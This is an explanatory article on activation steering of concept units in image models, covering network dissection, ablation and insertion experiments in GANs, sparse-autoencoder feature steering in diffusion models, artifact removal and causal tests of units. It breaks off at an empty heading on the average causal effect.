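# Activation steering of concept units in image models

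## What is a concept unit, and how is one changed?

Activation steering means changing the numbers a neural network computes as it runs, without retraining it. In image models, researchers often steer concept units, which are internal components whose activity matches something a person can recognise, such as trees, doors or a painting style. Switching off an image generator's tree units can make trees shrink or disappear from the picture. In a classifier, a network that assigns labels to images, switching off units can change the label.

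A unit is called a "concept unit" only because its activity matches the presence of a concept. It may be active wherever trees appear and still have no influence on them, because other units produce the trees. A unit is a controlling unit if deliberately changing it alters the concept in the output. If it is active when the concept is present but changing it leaves the concept the same, it is a co-occurring unit.

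### Units and feature maps

A neural network for images passes its input through a series of layers, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of many filters, which are small blocks of learned numbers called weights. Each filter slides over the grid of values from the previous layer and produces one number at every position. The numbers from one filter make up a channel, which *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) calls a unit. A unit's value at one position is an activation, and its values over all positions form a feature map.

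Suppose that a unit has this feature map for one image:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
0.0 & 0.1 & 0.0 & 0.2\\
0.1 & 2.6 & 3.1 & 0.3\\
0.0 & 2.9 & 3.4 & 0.2\\
0.1 & 0.4 & 0.3 & 0.0
\end{pmatrix}
$$

The unit is strongly active at the four central positions and almost inactive elsewhere. If the image shows a tree in the middle, and the high values also appear where the trees are in other images, "tree" is a plausible label for the unit. Real layers are much larger. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a widely used classifier, has 512 units, each with a 14 × 14 feature map, or about 100,000 activations per image.

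### From input to output in three kinds of model

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 classifier that labels photographs with one of 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" or "bedroom". Its 13 convolutional layers reduce a 224 × 224 image in stages to the 14 × 14 maps just described. Three further layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn those maps into one score per scene, and the scene with the highest score becomes the label. The network labeled 53.3% of held-out photographs correctly, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. Although its training labels named only scenes, some of its units came to match objects such as airplanes, snow and trees.

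A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces images and is trained as two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real photographs, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Researchers who study concept units mostly look at the generator. Both of these papers use a Progressive GAN, whose generator takes 512 random numbers and passes them through 15 convolutional layers as the grid grows from 4 × 4 to 256 × 256. If $z$ stands for the random numbers, $r$ for the activations at some hidden layer and $x$ for the finished image, then $r = h(z)$ and $x = f(r)$, where $h$ is the part of the generator before that layer and $f$ the part after it. Because the image is computed from $r$, the activations must contain the information about any tree that appears in it. The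 remaining question is whether a few identifiable units carry that information.

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. During training, a program adds random noise to photographs, and the network learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats a denoising step, which Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, write out in full and which has the form

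$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,\bigl(x_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\bigr).$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise, $y$ is the text prompt in numerical form, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are numbers fixed in advance by the amount of noise at step $t$. Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise and rescales the result. The same network runs at every step, so a hidden layer produces a sequence of activations for a single image. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* that coarse structure settles early in that sequence and detail late. Steering a diffusion model therefore requires choosing the steps at which to intervene as well as the positions. Yeung and colleagues' set-up took 50 steps, while SDXL Turbo, which Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) examined in *One-Step is Enough*, needs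 between one and four.

The prompt reaches the image through cross-attention. A text encoder first turns each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Learned weight matrices then convert each image position into a query $Q$, and each token into a key $K$ and a value $V$. The layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

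where $d$ is the length of a query. In words: the layer compares a position's query with the key of every token, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the tokens' values. A position that gives "tree" a weight of 0.9 and "house" a weight of 0.1 receives mostly tree information. In most text-to-image models the noise predictor gets its guidance only through these layers, according to Hintersdorf and colleagues, and much of the search for concept-specific parts of diffusion models has concentrated there.

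### How network dissection labels a unit

The images that activate a unit most strongly give a first impression of what the unit matches. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this impression with a score that measures how well the unit's activations outline a concept in an image.

First, a program enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the image, filling in the values between the original positions by interpolation. It then applies a threshold. In the 2017 version the threshold is the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions over the whole data set. What lies above the threshold is the unit's active region, $M_u(x)$ for unit $u$ and image $x$. The program compares this region with a segmentation, a map of which pixels belong to which concept; $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels that belong to concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

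$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. The unit takes the label of the concept with the highest IoU, if that score is above a cut-off, which Bau and colleagues set at 0.04.

Suppose the feature map above comes from an image of 8 × 8 pixels. To keep the arithmetic simple, each entry of the map becomes a block of 2 × 2 pixels, without interpolation, and the threshold is 2.0. Four entries pass it, so the active region has 16 pixels, in rows 3 to 6 and columns 3 to 6. Suppose also that the tree in the image fills rows 1 to 5 of the same columns, or 20 pixels. The two regions share the 12 pixels in rows 3 to 5 and together cover 16 + 20 − 12 = 24 pixels, so the IoU is 12/24 = 0.5. If the unit is also active over 16 pixels of a second image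 that contains no tree, the intersection summed over both images is still 12 pixels but the union grows to 40, and the IoU drops to 0.3 because the unit is active where the concept is absent.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the IoU cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and lacking further justification. For two regions of equal size, it corresponds to an overlap of less than 8% of each. IoU scores are low partly because the activation threshold keeps the active region small. If that region covers 0.5% of all pixels and the concept covers 10%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05 even when every active pixel falls on the concept. A unit with a low IoU can still provide a useful signal. One unit in the VGG-16 scene classifier reached an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes, at a threshold that let through the top 1% of activations. Yet testing whether its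 peak activation exceeded 23.4 separated airplane photographs from others in a different data set with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that other cut-offs changed the number of labelled units but left the ranking of networks stable.

For the same reason, comparing scores from different papers requires some care. For GANs, Bau and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept, picking the one that made the thresholded map most informative about the segmentation. A unit in a dining room generator reached an IoU of 0.34 for tables, and one in a living room generator reached 0.29 for sofas. These scores are not directly comparable with the airplane unit's 0.09.

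Segmentation is another source of error. The 2017 study used photographs in which people had marked the concepts. Generated images have no such markings, so the GAN studies use a second neural network to segment them. That network can fail on distorted images, as it did when it detected "sky" and "ground" in images from an older bedroom GAN. It can also lack a category for what a unit matches. For this reason, dissection gave no confident label to a unit in a living-room generator that was consistently active on the white strips at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures.

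Human judges accept many of the labels, but not all. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier, raters accepted 71% of the labels that dissection produced and 91% of labels written by people. At the first layer, where colours and textures dominate, they accepted 37% of dissection's labels and 82% of those written by people. In the living-room generator, people described 201 of 512 units consistently. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these, and most raters accepted the label for 149 of them. Dissection gave no confident label to the other 47 units that people could describe, so a missing label is weak evidence that a unit matches nothing.

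### Why "detector" is the wrong word for a generator's unit

Bau and colleagues call a unit with a high enough IoU a "detector" of the concept. The word fits in a classifier, where the unit responds to an existing photograph and later layers use that response to choose a label.

In a GAN, by contrast, units activate before there is an image. One unit in a kitchen generator is active where lamp shades will appear, so it cannot be detecting them. Bau and colleagues describe the unit as part of the computation that renders the object, although they use the term "object detectors" in the heading of their section on GANs. Dissection of a generator compares a unit's feature map with the image that the network produces afterwards.

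Such a unit does not necessarily cause the lamp shade, even though it is active first. Several units may be active before every lamp shade appears, and perhaps only some of them influence it. In the same generator, the peak activation of a window unit predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the finished image will contain a large window, yet the generator often produces large windows while that unit is inactive, presumably by means of other units. To find out what a unit contributes, researchers have to change it and look at the result.

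Diffusion models fall in between. At every step after the first, a unit responds to a partly denoised image and helps shape the next one.

### Three ways to change an activation

The simplest operation is to set the unit to a fixed value $k$ at chosen positions:

$$r = k.$$

Setting $k = 0$ is called ablation, and setting $k$ to a high value is called insertion. For insertion, Bau and colleagues used the unit's average activation at places where the concept is present. All other activations in the layer stay unchanged, and the later layers run as usual on the altered input. The average causal effect (ACE) measures how far the units control the concept by comparing images with the units forced on and forced off, averaged over many images and positions.

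The second operation multiplies the existing activation by a factor $\gamma$:

$$r \leftarrow \gamma r.$$

A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 amounts to ablation, 2 doubles the activation and −1 reverses its sign. Scaling can strengthen or weaken a concept where its unit is already active, but it cannot insert the concept where the activation is zero, as setting the activation to a chosen value can. In the feature map above, doubling turns the largest value, 3.4, into 6.8 but leaves the 0.0 in the top left corner unchanged. Setting that corner to 3 would create activity there.

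The third operation works on the whole layer. Let $h$ be the vector of all the units' activations at one position, $d$ a direction (a vector of the same length) and $s$ a strength. Then

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,d.$$

Setting and scaling a unit are special cases of adding along a direction $d$. If $d$ has a 1 for one unit and zeros elsewhere, adding $s = k - r$ along it sets the unit to $k$, and adding $s = (\gamma - 1)r$ scales the unit by $\gamma$. The general form is useful because $d$ can also involve hundreds of units at once. Surkov and colleagues' program adds a direction only at the positions inside a region that the user draws on the image.

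### Directions and sparse autoencoders

Evidence suggests that single units line up with concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures of units do, which makes them a sensible place to look for concepts. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256. The rotation loses no information, since a later layer can undo it exactly, so the network can still classify just as well. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%.

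They do not line up perfectly. Many units are active for several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, and changing such a unit disturbs all of them. A layer with only two units is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the concept "tree" has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "door" has the direction (0.6, −0.8). An image position with tree and door each at strength 5 then has the activations

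$$5\,(0.8,\,0.6) + 5\,(0.6,\,-0.8) = (7,\,-1).$$

A researcher who wants to remove the tree might ablate the first unit, which contributes most to it. The activations become (0, −1). Measured along the two directions, the tree drops from 5 to −0.6, but the door also drops from 5 to 0.8. Subtracting 5 times the tree direction instead gives (3, −4), which is the door at strength 5, so this removes the tree without the side effect of weakening the door.

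In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that learns a set of candidates from recorded activations. It has an encoder and a decoder. In the form that Surkov and colleagues use, with $z$ for the output of the encoder, the equations are

$$z = \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}\right), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

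The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a longer list $z$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. The decoder computes a reconstruction $\hat h$ from the remaining entries, and training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each entry $z_k$ is the activation of one sparse feature, and column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $w_k$, is that feature's decoder direction. The SAE therefore approximates $h$ as an offset plus a sum of a few decoder directions, each $w_k$ multiplied by $z_k$. For SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues' best SAEs had 5,120 features for vectors of 1,280 numbers and kept 160 features active at each position. They trained each SAE on 384 million such vectors, collected while the model generated images for 1.5 million prompts.

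The dictionary is larger than the layer because a network may represent more concepts than it has units by letting their directions overlap, a hypothesis called superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a conditional claim and describes the decoder's columns as candidate directions. The caution is reasonable because the dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few features, not to match human concepts. Superposition would also make it harder to change one concept without affecting others. The tree and door directions in the example are at right angles, so removing one left the other intact. A layer with 1,280 units has room for only 1,280 directions at right angles to each other, so some of the 5,120 features must overlap.

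Steering a sparse feature combines scaling with addition. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, multiply the activation of feature $k$ by $\gamma$ and leave the others alone. They could then decode the altered list and put the result in place of $h$. But the SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and its errors would enter the network together with the intended change. They therefore keep the original vector and add only the difference between the two reconstructions:

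$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z) = h + (\gamma - 1)\,z_k\,w_k.$$

The offset cancels, and so does every feature except $k$. With $\gamma = 1$ the formula returns the original activations. With $\gamma = 0$ it subtracts the feature's whole contribution, as in the tree example, where $z_k = 5$. A negative $\gamma$ reverses the direction of that contribution. As with a single unit, the formula has no effect where the feature's activation is zero. To insert the feature there, the researcher adds its decoder direction at a chosen strength.

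### Two meanings of "neuron"

Much of the literature on diffusion models uses "neuron" where the GAN literature uses "unit", but authors use "neuron" in two different senses.

Some researchers use "neuron" to mean a unit that has an activation. Surkov and colleagues compare their sparse features with the neurons of the fully connected layers in SDXL Turbo's transformer blocks, 51,200 in each block. Hintersdorf and colleagues use the word for one output of the layer that computes the values $V$ in cross-attention, and they deactivate a neuron by setting that output to 0. This is ablation in the usual sense, although such a neuron has one value for each token of the prompt, whereas a feature map has one for each position in the image.

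Other papers use "neuron" to mean a single weight. In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) look for "concept neurons", which are parameters of the attention layers. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, likewise define a concept neuron as one parameter in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) calls the entries of a weight matrix "weight neurons".

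Changing a weight alters one input's contribution to a unit, while activation steering changes the unit's whole output. For example, a unit with inputs 1, 0.5 and 2 and weights 2, 3 and −0.5 has an activation of 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5. Setting the second weight to zero removes the second input's contribution and leaves an activation of 1. Setting the activation itself to zero removes all three contributions. A changed weight also affects every image and every position until someone restores it, but activation steering can be limited to one region of one image.

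Switching off concept units can have opposite effects on the image. Hintersdorf and colleagues switch off their neurons, and the model stops reproducing a training image it had memorised. Liu and colleagues "shut" their neurons by multiplying the selected weights by zero, which makes the chosen subject appear. They had picked those weights because shrinking them makes the model better at drawing that subject.

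## What happens to a generated image when concept units are switched off or forced on?

Bau and colleagues published the founding experiments on steering concept units in 2018 and, with revised methods, in 2020. They used Progressive GANs (described in the previous section), each trained on photographs of one kind of scene. The church generator, for example, was trained on 1.26 million photographs of church exteriors.

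The main experiments changed units in the fourth convolutional layer, which has 512 units with feature maps of 8 × 8 positions. Each position corresponds roughly to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the final 256 × 256 image. Dissection of a living-room generator supports this choice of layer. Almost no unit in the first layer matched an object, whereas many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts. From layer 10 on, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. A change in layer 4 can therefore target an object and still leave eleven layers to determine its appearance.

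Objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so the researchers changed units in sets of 20, just under 4% of the layer. For a given concept and generator, they used the same 20 units in every image. In 2018 they searched for the units with the largest measured effect on the concept, which the next section explains. In 2020 they took the units with the highest IoU for the concept.

### Removing trees from churches

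In a 2020 experiment, Bau and colleagues ranked the units of layer 4 by their IoU with trees. As they switched off more units, starting with the highest-ranked, the trees became fewer and smaller. Switching off 20 units reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 randomly generated images. Buildings stayed as they were, and the images looked about as realistic as before.

These 20 units clearly play a large part in producing trees, but almost half of the tree area survived the ablation and must depend on other units. The 53.3% figure is an estimate, because the pixels were counted by a segmentation network with a mean IoU of only 23.4% across object classes. But the same network counted them before and after the ablation, so a tendency to overcount or undercount trees would affect both counts.

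Where a tree disappeared, the generator often filled in the parts of the building behind it, including walls and windows. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator computes more of the scene than the picture shows, so that the activations at one position describe both a tree and the wall behind it, and the later layers normally draw only the tree. It is also possible that nothing in layer 4 described a wall there, and that the later layers extend the neighbouring building into the gap once the tree units are off. One could test this by checking whether the building units are already active behind trees in the unedited image. Either way, the generator does more than replay stored pictures, because it produces a plausible wall where the original image had none.

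### Why chairs are harder to remove than curtains

In 2018, Bau and colleagues tried to remove five kinds of object from generated conference rooms. They switched off 20 units for each kind and measured the share of that object's pixels that disappeared across 1,000 images. Most of the people, curtains and windows vanished. Tables and chairs became smaller and less dense but rarely disappeared.

How hard an object was to remove also depended on the scene. The researchers repeated the window experiment in generators for five kinds of scene, with a new set of 20 window units for each. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms. In some of the other scenes, they only became smaller or fewer, or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings. In bedrooms, they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms.

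Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of removing an object depends on how optional the generator has learned to make it. Curtains are optional in a conference room, but chairs are close to essential. The researchers also point out that modern building codes require windows in bedrooms, so few of the bedroom photographs used to train a generator would lack them.

The ablations alone do not establish this hypothesis. The same pattern could result from the number of units that help draw an object. The living-room generator has 65 units in layer 4 that match sofas, and the dining-room generator has 31 in layer 3 that match tables or parts of tables. If a similar number of units draw the chairs in a conference room, switching off 20 leaves enough to keep drawing them. Both explanations could be true, since training may devote more units to an object that has to appear in every picture,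 but they predict different results for larger ablations. If chairs remain only because the ablation was limited to 20 units, switching off 60 chair units should remove most of them. If chairs are tied to everything the generator has learned about conference rooms, some should remain, or the rest of the room should become distorted as they disappear.

### Two ways to choose the value for insertion

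Forcing a unit on requires a choice of value, and the two studies chose differently.

In the 2018 average over places where the concept is present, positions that the concept covers completely count more than those it covers in part. Suppose a door covers the whole of one position, where a unit has an activation of 6, and half of another, where the activation is 3. The weighted average is

$$k = \frac{1 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 3}{1 + 0.5} = 5.$$

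A third position, with no door, has a weight of zero and does not affect the result. The researchers compute this average over many images to get one value for each unit and concept, so a unit can have different values for doors and windows.

The 2020 value is the level that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions over all images. The researchers used the same threshold in that study to outline the unit's active region for the IoU. In 1,000 images, a unit in layer 4 has 64,000 activations, and roughly 640 of them lie above this level. The value is simple to compute because it depends only on the unit and not on the concept it matches, but how strong an insertion it produces depends on how often the unit is active. The threshold lies towards the upper end of a unit's strong activations if they occur at 5% of positions, but below all of them if they occur at only 0.5%.

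Both values come from activations in ordinary images, so neither pushes a unit far outside its usual range. A later section covers larger and negative values.

### Doors appear on buildings but not in the sky

In 2018, Bau and colleagues tested insertion in the church generator by forcing 20 door units to their average door values at a single position of the 8 × 8 map. The same change produced a different door on each of five buildings, with a size, orientation, material and style that suited the building. In an example on their project page, a large stone wall gets a heavy door facing left, while a small hut gets a little curtain door facing right. If the chosen position already had a door, that door could become larger.

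At most positions, however, no door appeared. The researchers could easily add doors to buildings, particularly where there were bricks or a window, but could not produce one in the sky or on a tree. For the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tried the insertion at every position of 10,000 generated images, this time with the top-1% values, and counted the new door pixels. As before, adding a door on top of an existing window worked especially well, and adding one to a tree or the sky was nearly impossible. The two studies used different values and chose their units differently, so the dependence on context is unlikely to result from either choice.

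Forcing the door units on makes a door more likely at a given position, but the rest of the network determines whether it appears and what it looks like. The other 492 units keep their activations there and still represent a brick wall or sky. Neighbouring positions also affect the result, because each later filter combines values from several positions.

An insertion can fail because of where it is tried. Door units produce doors on a wall but have no effect in the sky, so a researcher who tested them only in the sky might wrongly conclude that they accompany doors without causing them. An average over all positions, such as the average causal effect (ACE), combines places where the units have a strong effect with places where they have none.

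### Following an insertion through the later layers

When forcing door units on in the sky produces no door, the added activity must lose its effect somewhere between layer 4 and the final image. To find out where, Bau and colleagues forced the 20 door units on at sampled positions and measured how much each later layer changed.

Raw changes are hard to compare because some units have much larger activations than others. The researchers divided each unit's change by that unit's average absolute activation. A change of 0.5 becomes 2 in a unit whose average absolute activation is 0.25, but 0.1 in a unit where it is 5. They then averaged these relative changes over all units in a layer.

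Inserting a door made a small change in layer 4, which grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. The effect on layer 14, the last layer before the image's colours are produced, was stronger when the door was inserted near a building than near trees or sky. Bau and colleagues conclude that later layers can "veto" a door that does not suit its surroundings.

The measurements show how large the change is in each layer, but they do not identify which units or weights suppress an unsuitable door, and the paper lists this as an open question. The suppression may not require a special mechanism for rejecting doors. Later filters may have learned to draw a door only when door and wall activity occur together, because the training photographs always showed doors with walls.

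### Switching off units that cause defects

Generated images sometimes contain artifacts, visible defects that a photograph would not have. Bau and colleagues asked whether particular units cause them. For each of the 512 units in layer 4, they looked at the ten images out of 1,000 in which the unit was most active. In about ten minutes, they marked 20 units whose top images had noticeable defects. They then switched these units off.

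They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. A program passes both sets through an existing image classifier and records a list of activations for every image. It then summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ of these lists and by their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the activations vary and how they vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated, the score is

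$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the classifier produced only one number per image, the formula would reduce to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Real images with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and generated ones with mean 5 and standard deviation 3, would have an FID of 3² + 2² = 13. A lower score is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero.

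Switching off the 20 artifact units improved the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. Human judges also found the images more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of comparisons when the artifact units were off, compared with 49.9% when random units were off. The comparison with random units rules out the possibility that switching off any 4% of the layer improves the generator.

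However, the researchers measured this improvement in FID on 10,000 generated images in which the artifact units were highly active. These images had the most to repair, so an average image from the same generator would presumably improve less.

*On the Units of GANs*, an extended abstract by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), reports different figures for the same experiment. The FID falls from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 for random units, and judges prefer the repaired images in 79.0% of comparisons. The relative improvement in FID is 39%, similar to the 37% reported in 2018.

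The 2018 paper also describes a way to find artifact units without human inspection. Bau and colleagues generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, computed the FID of the 10,000 images in which it was most active. They then switched off the 20 units with the worst scores. Only ten of these were among the 20 that people had marked, but the result was almost as good, with an FID of 27.6. Switching off all 30 units from the two lists gave 26.1. These results suggest that several units contribute to the same defects and that neither list is complete.

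### Automatic correction over several layers

A unit can score badly on this automatic test without causing any defect. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found one such unit in a church generator. It had the fifth-worst FID among the 512 units in its layer, but the images in which it was most active looked natural. They may have differed from the average church photograph only in showing an unusual kind of scene.

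Tousi and colleagues therefore tried to locate the defects themselves. They labelled 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or defective and trained a classifier to distinguish normal, defective and real images. They then used a method called GradCAM to mark the regions of each defective image that contributed most to the classifier's decision. To find units that matched these regions, they calculated the IoU between the regions and each unit's active region, as in network dissection, and averaged it over the defective images to get the unit's "defective score".

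Switching off the 20 units with the highest scores in one layer repaired some defects but left others. Texture errors on a church wall remained because the 20 units did not include all of those responsible. The errors disappeared when the researchers switched off 15 texture units they had picked by hand. Switching off many more units shrank a stain in the sky but also degraded the trees and the church.

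Their final method spreads a milder change over several layers. From the first layer to the sixth, it takes the 20% of units with the highest defective scores and multiplies each activation $h$ by a factor:

$$h \leftarrow \lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{DS})\,h.$$

$\mathrm{DS}$ is the unit's defective score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. A unit with a score of 0.8 keeps 18% of its activation, and one with a score of 0.1 keeps 81%. The program corrects the layers in order, so each layer receives activations that the previous step has already adjusted.

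The researchers tested the methods on 1,000 defective images from each of three Progressive GANs and obtained these FID scores:

| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Defective images, unchanged | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID off | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with the highest defective scores off | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
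| Milder correction over several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The corrected churches score almost as well as normal ones. For faces the gain is small, and the older method of selecting units by FID makes the score worse. These scores can't be compared with those from 2018, because FID depends on the number of images and Tousi and colleagues used far fewer.

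People relabelled 500 corrected images from each generator and judged about half to be normal (53.0% of the faces, 54.5% of the churches and 46.8% of the bedrooms). They judged a larger share to be improved, from 86.1% of the churches to 96.0% of the faces. However, they had been asked about specific types of defect, and an image could improve in that respect while losing something else. In some portraits, the correction removed a person's glasses along with a flaw in the background. In others it changed the angle of the face, and one church came out with a different structure. Tousi and colleagues suspect that their classifier had learned to associate glasses with defects. If so, the method switched off units for glasses because glasses often appeared in defective pictures.

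### A defect that moves when a unit is switched off

StyleGAN, a successor to the Progressive GAN, often produced portraits with a small round blemish. Tan, Wen and Yang (2021), in *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, looked for its origin by ablation. They used a version trained without the random noise that StyleGAN adds in every layer, because the noise could also have shifted the blemish. When they switched off the unit that was most active at the blemish in a layer with 8 × 8 positions, the blemish moved to another part of the picture. It moved again when they switched off the most active unit at the new place, but switching off further units had little effect on its position.

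In a later layer with 128 × 128 positions, however, switching off single units changed the blemish's colour or texture but did not remove it. The blemish remained even when the researchers switched off all the units but one. By that stage it had spread to so many units that no small set controlled it.

Tan and colleagues trace the problem to a normalisation step that StyleGAN applies to every feature map. The step subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the positions have very large values and the rest are close to zero, the large values come out at about

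$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

The normalisation gives smaller regions larger values. A facial feature that covers a quarter of the map ends up at about 1.7, while a blemish that covers 4 of the 1,024 positions in a 32 × 32 map ends up at about 16. This amplifies any small patch of high activity, whichever unit it starts in. Switching off the strongest unit lets the next strongest patch take its place, which would explain why the blemish moves. Tan and colleagues' remedy is a different normalisation layer.

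Switching off the unit in the 8 × 8 layer moves the blemish but does not remove it. Someone who checked only the original location would find a clean patch of skin or background and wrongly count the ablation as a success, so a test for controlling units has to examine the whole image.

### Painting with units

Bau and colleagues built GANPaint, a drawing program based on ablation and insertion. The user picks a concept such as "tree", "door" or "dome" and brushes over part of a generated image. Drawing forces the concept's 20 units on at the positions under the brush, and erasing sets them to zero. In one example, Bau and colleagues paint a dome over a church steeple, and the generator replaces the steeple and fits the dome to the building. As in the door experiment, the effect depends on context, so painting a door into the sky usually changes nothing.

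The first version could edit only images that the generator had made. An extension to real photographs followed from Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*. Their program first looks for activations in layer 4 from which the generator would reproduce the photograph. It then replaces the activations $r$ by

$$r' = (1 - m) \odot r + m \odot (s\,p),$$

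where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The mask $m$ is 1 for the concept's units at the brushed positions and 0 everywhere else, $p$ holds each unit's average activation for the concept, and $s$ is a strength that the user chooses. If a unit averages 4 for domes, a strength of 0 sets it to 0 and erases, a strength of 1 sets it to 4, and a strength of 1.5 sets it to 6. The program can also take $p$ from a reference picture, to give a tree or a lawn the look of another one. For domes this changed the shape but not the colour.

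The main difficulty is that the generator cannot reproduce most photographs exactly. A generator trained on churches, for instance, drops people and vehicles from the scene. To keep such details, the program slightly adjusts the later layers until the unedited part of the result matches the photograph, which takes up to 30 seconds per edit. It leaves the early layers unchanged so that the concept units keep their roles. In a comparison of 20 edits, judges chose the adjusted version over the generator's unadjusted output 62.6% of the time. They chose it over the best conventional technique for blending the edited region into the photograph only 52.8% of the time.

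When a user tried to erase all the chairs from one photograph, the program set the chair units to zero. The chairs shrank, but distorted shapes that looked like chair legs remained on the floor.

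## How is it tested whether a unit causes a concept to appear?

Researchers test a unit by forcing it on and off and measuring how much of the concept the image contains each time. They need this test because a unit's activation can match the presence of a concept without causing it. For example, unit 314 in the kitchen generator predicts large windows with 78.2% accuracy, but this alone does not show that the unit makes windows appear. Bau and colleagues measured that accuracy on 800 images in which windows covered more than 5% of the picture and 800 in which they did not, predicting a large window whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 8.03.

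The generator drew large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so it does not need the unit for every window. Observation alone cannot show whether the unit helps produce the windows that appear while it is active or is merely active at the same time.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating three questions: whether A goes together with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence that is enough to answer one question is not enough to answer the next. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the inner workings of neural networks and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. But they judged a claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

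### Why a unit can match a concept it does not control

Two units can be active in the same places because they share a cause. Suppose that early activity in the church generator marks a region as countryside, and that this activity drives one unit that draws trees and another that tints the air behind them. The second unit's activity would match the location of the trees quite well, but ablating that unit would not remove any trees.

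A unit can also be active when a concept appears only because it takes input from the units that cause the concept. A later layer might contain a unit that takes its input from the tree units and darkens the ground below the branches. Switching it off would remove the shade but leave the tree.

Ablating one unit at a time can miss units that cause a concept to appear. If either of two units is enough to produce a tree, switching off one has no visible effect because the other is still active. A researcher who ablated just one of them would wrongly conclude that it only co-occurs with trees.

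The segmentation network may also mislabel objects. If it labels hedges as trees, a unit that controls hedges will count as a tree unit, and forcing the unit on will produce more hedges.

These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the unit:

| Why the unit is active at trees | Unit switched off | Unit forced on | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps draw them | Trees shrink | Trees appear or grow | Repeat on new images |
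| Shared cause | Trees stay | No new trees | Look for what else changes, such as haze |
| By-product | Trees stay | No new trees | Switch off the tree units and see whether this unit goes quiet |
| Duplicate | Trees stay | Trees appear or grow | Switch off both duplicates |
| Wrong label | Hedges shrink | Hedges appear or grow | Have people look at the images |

Researchers cannot tell whether a unit is a shared cause of a concept, a by-product or a duplicate by switching off that unit alone. They also have to force it on or change several units together.

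### The average causal effect

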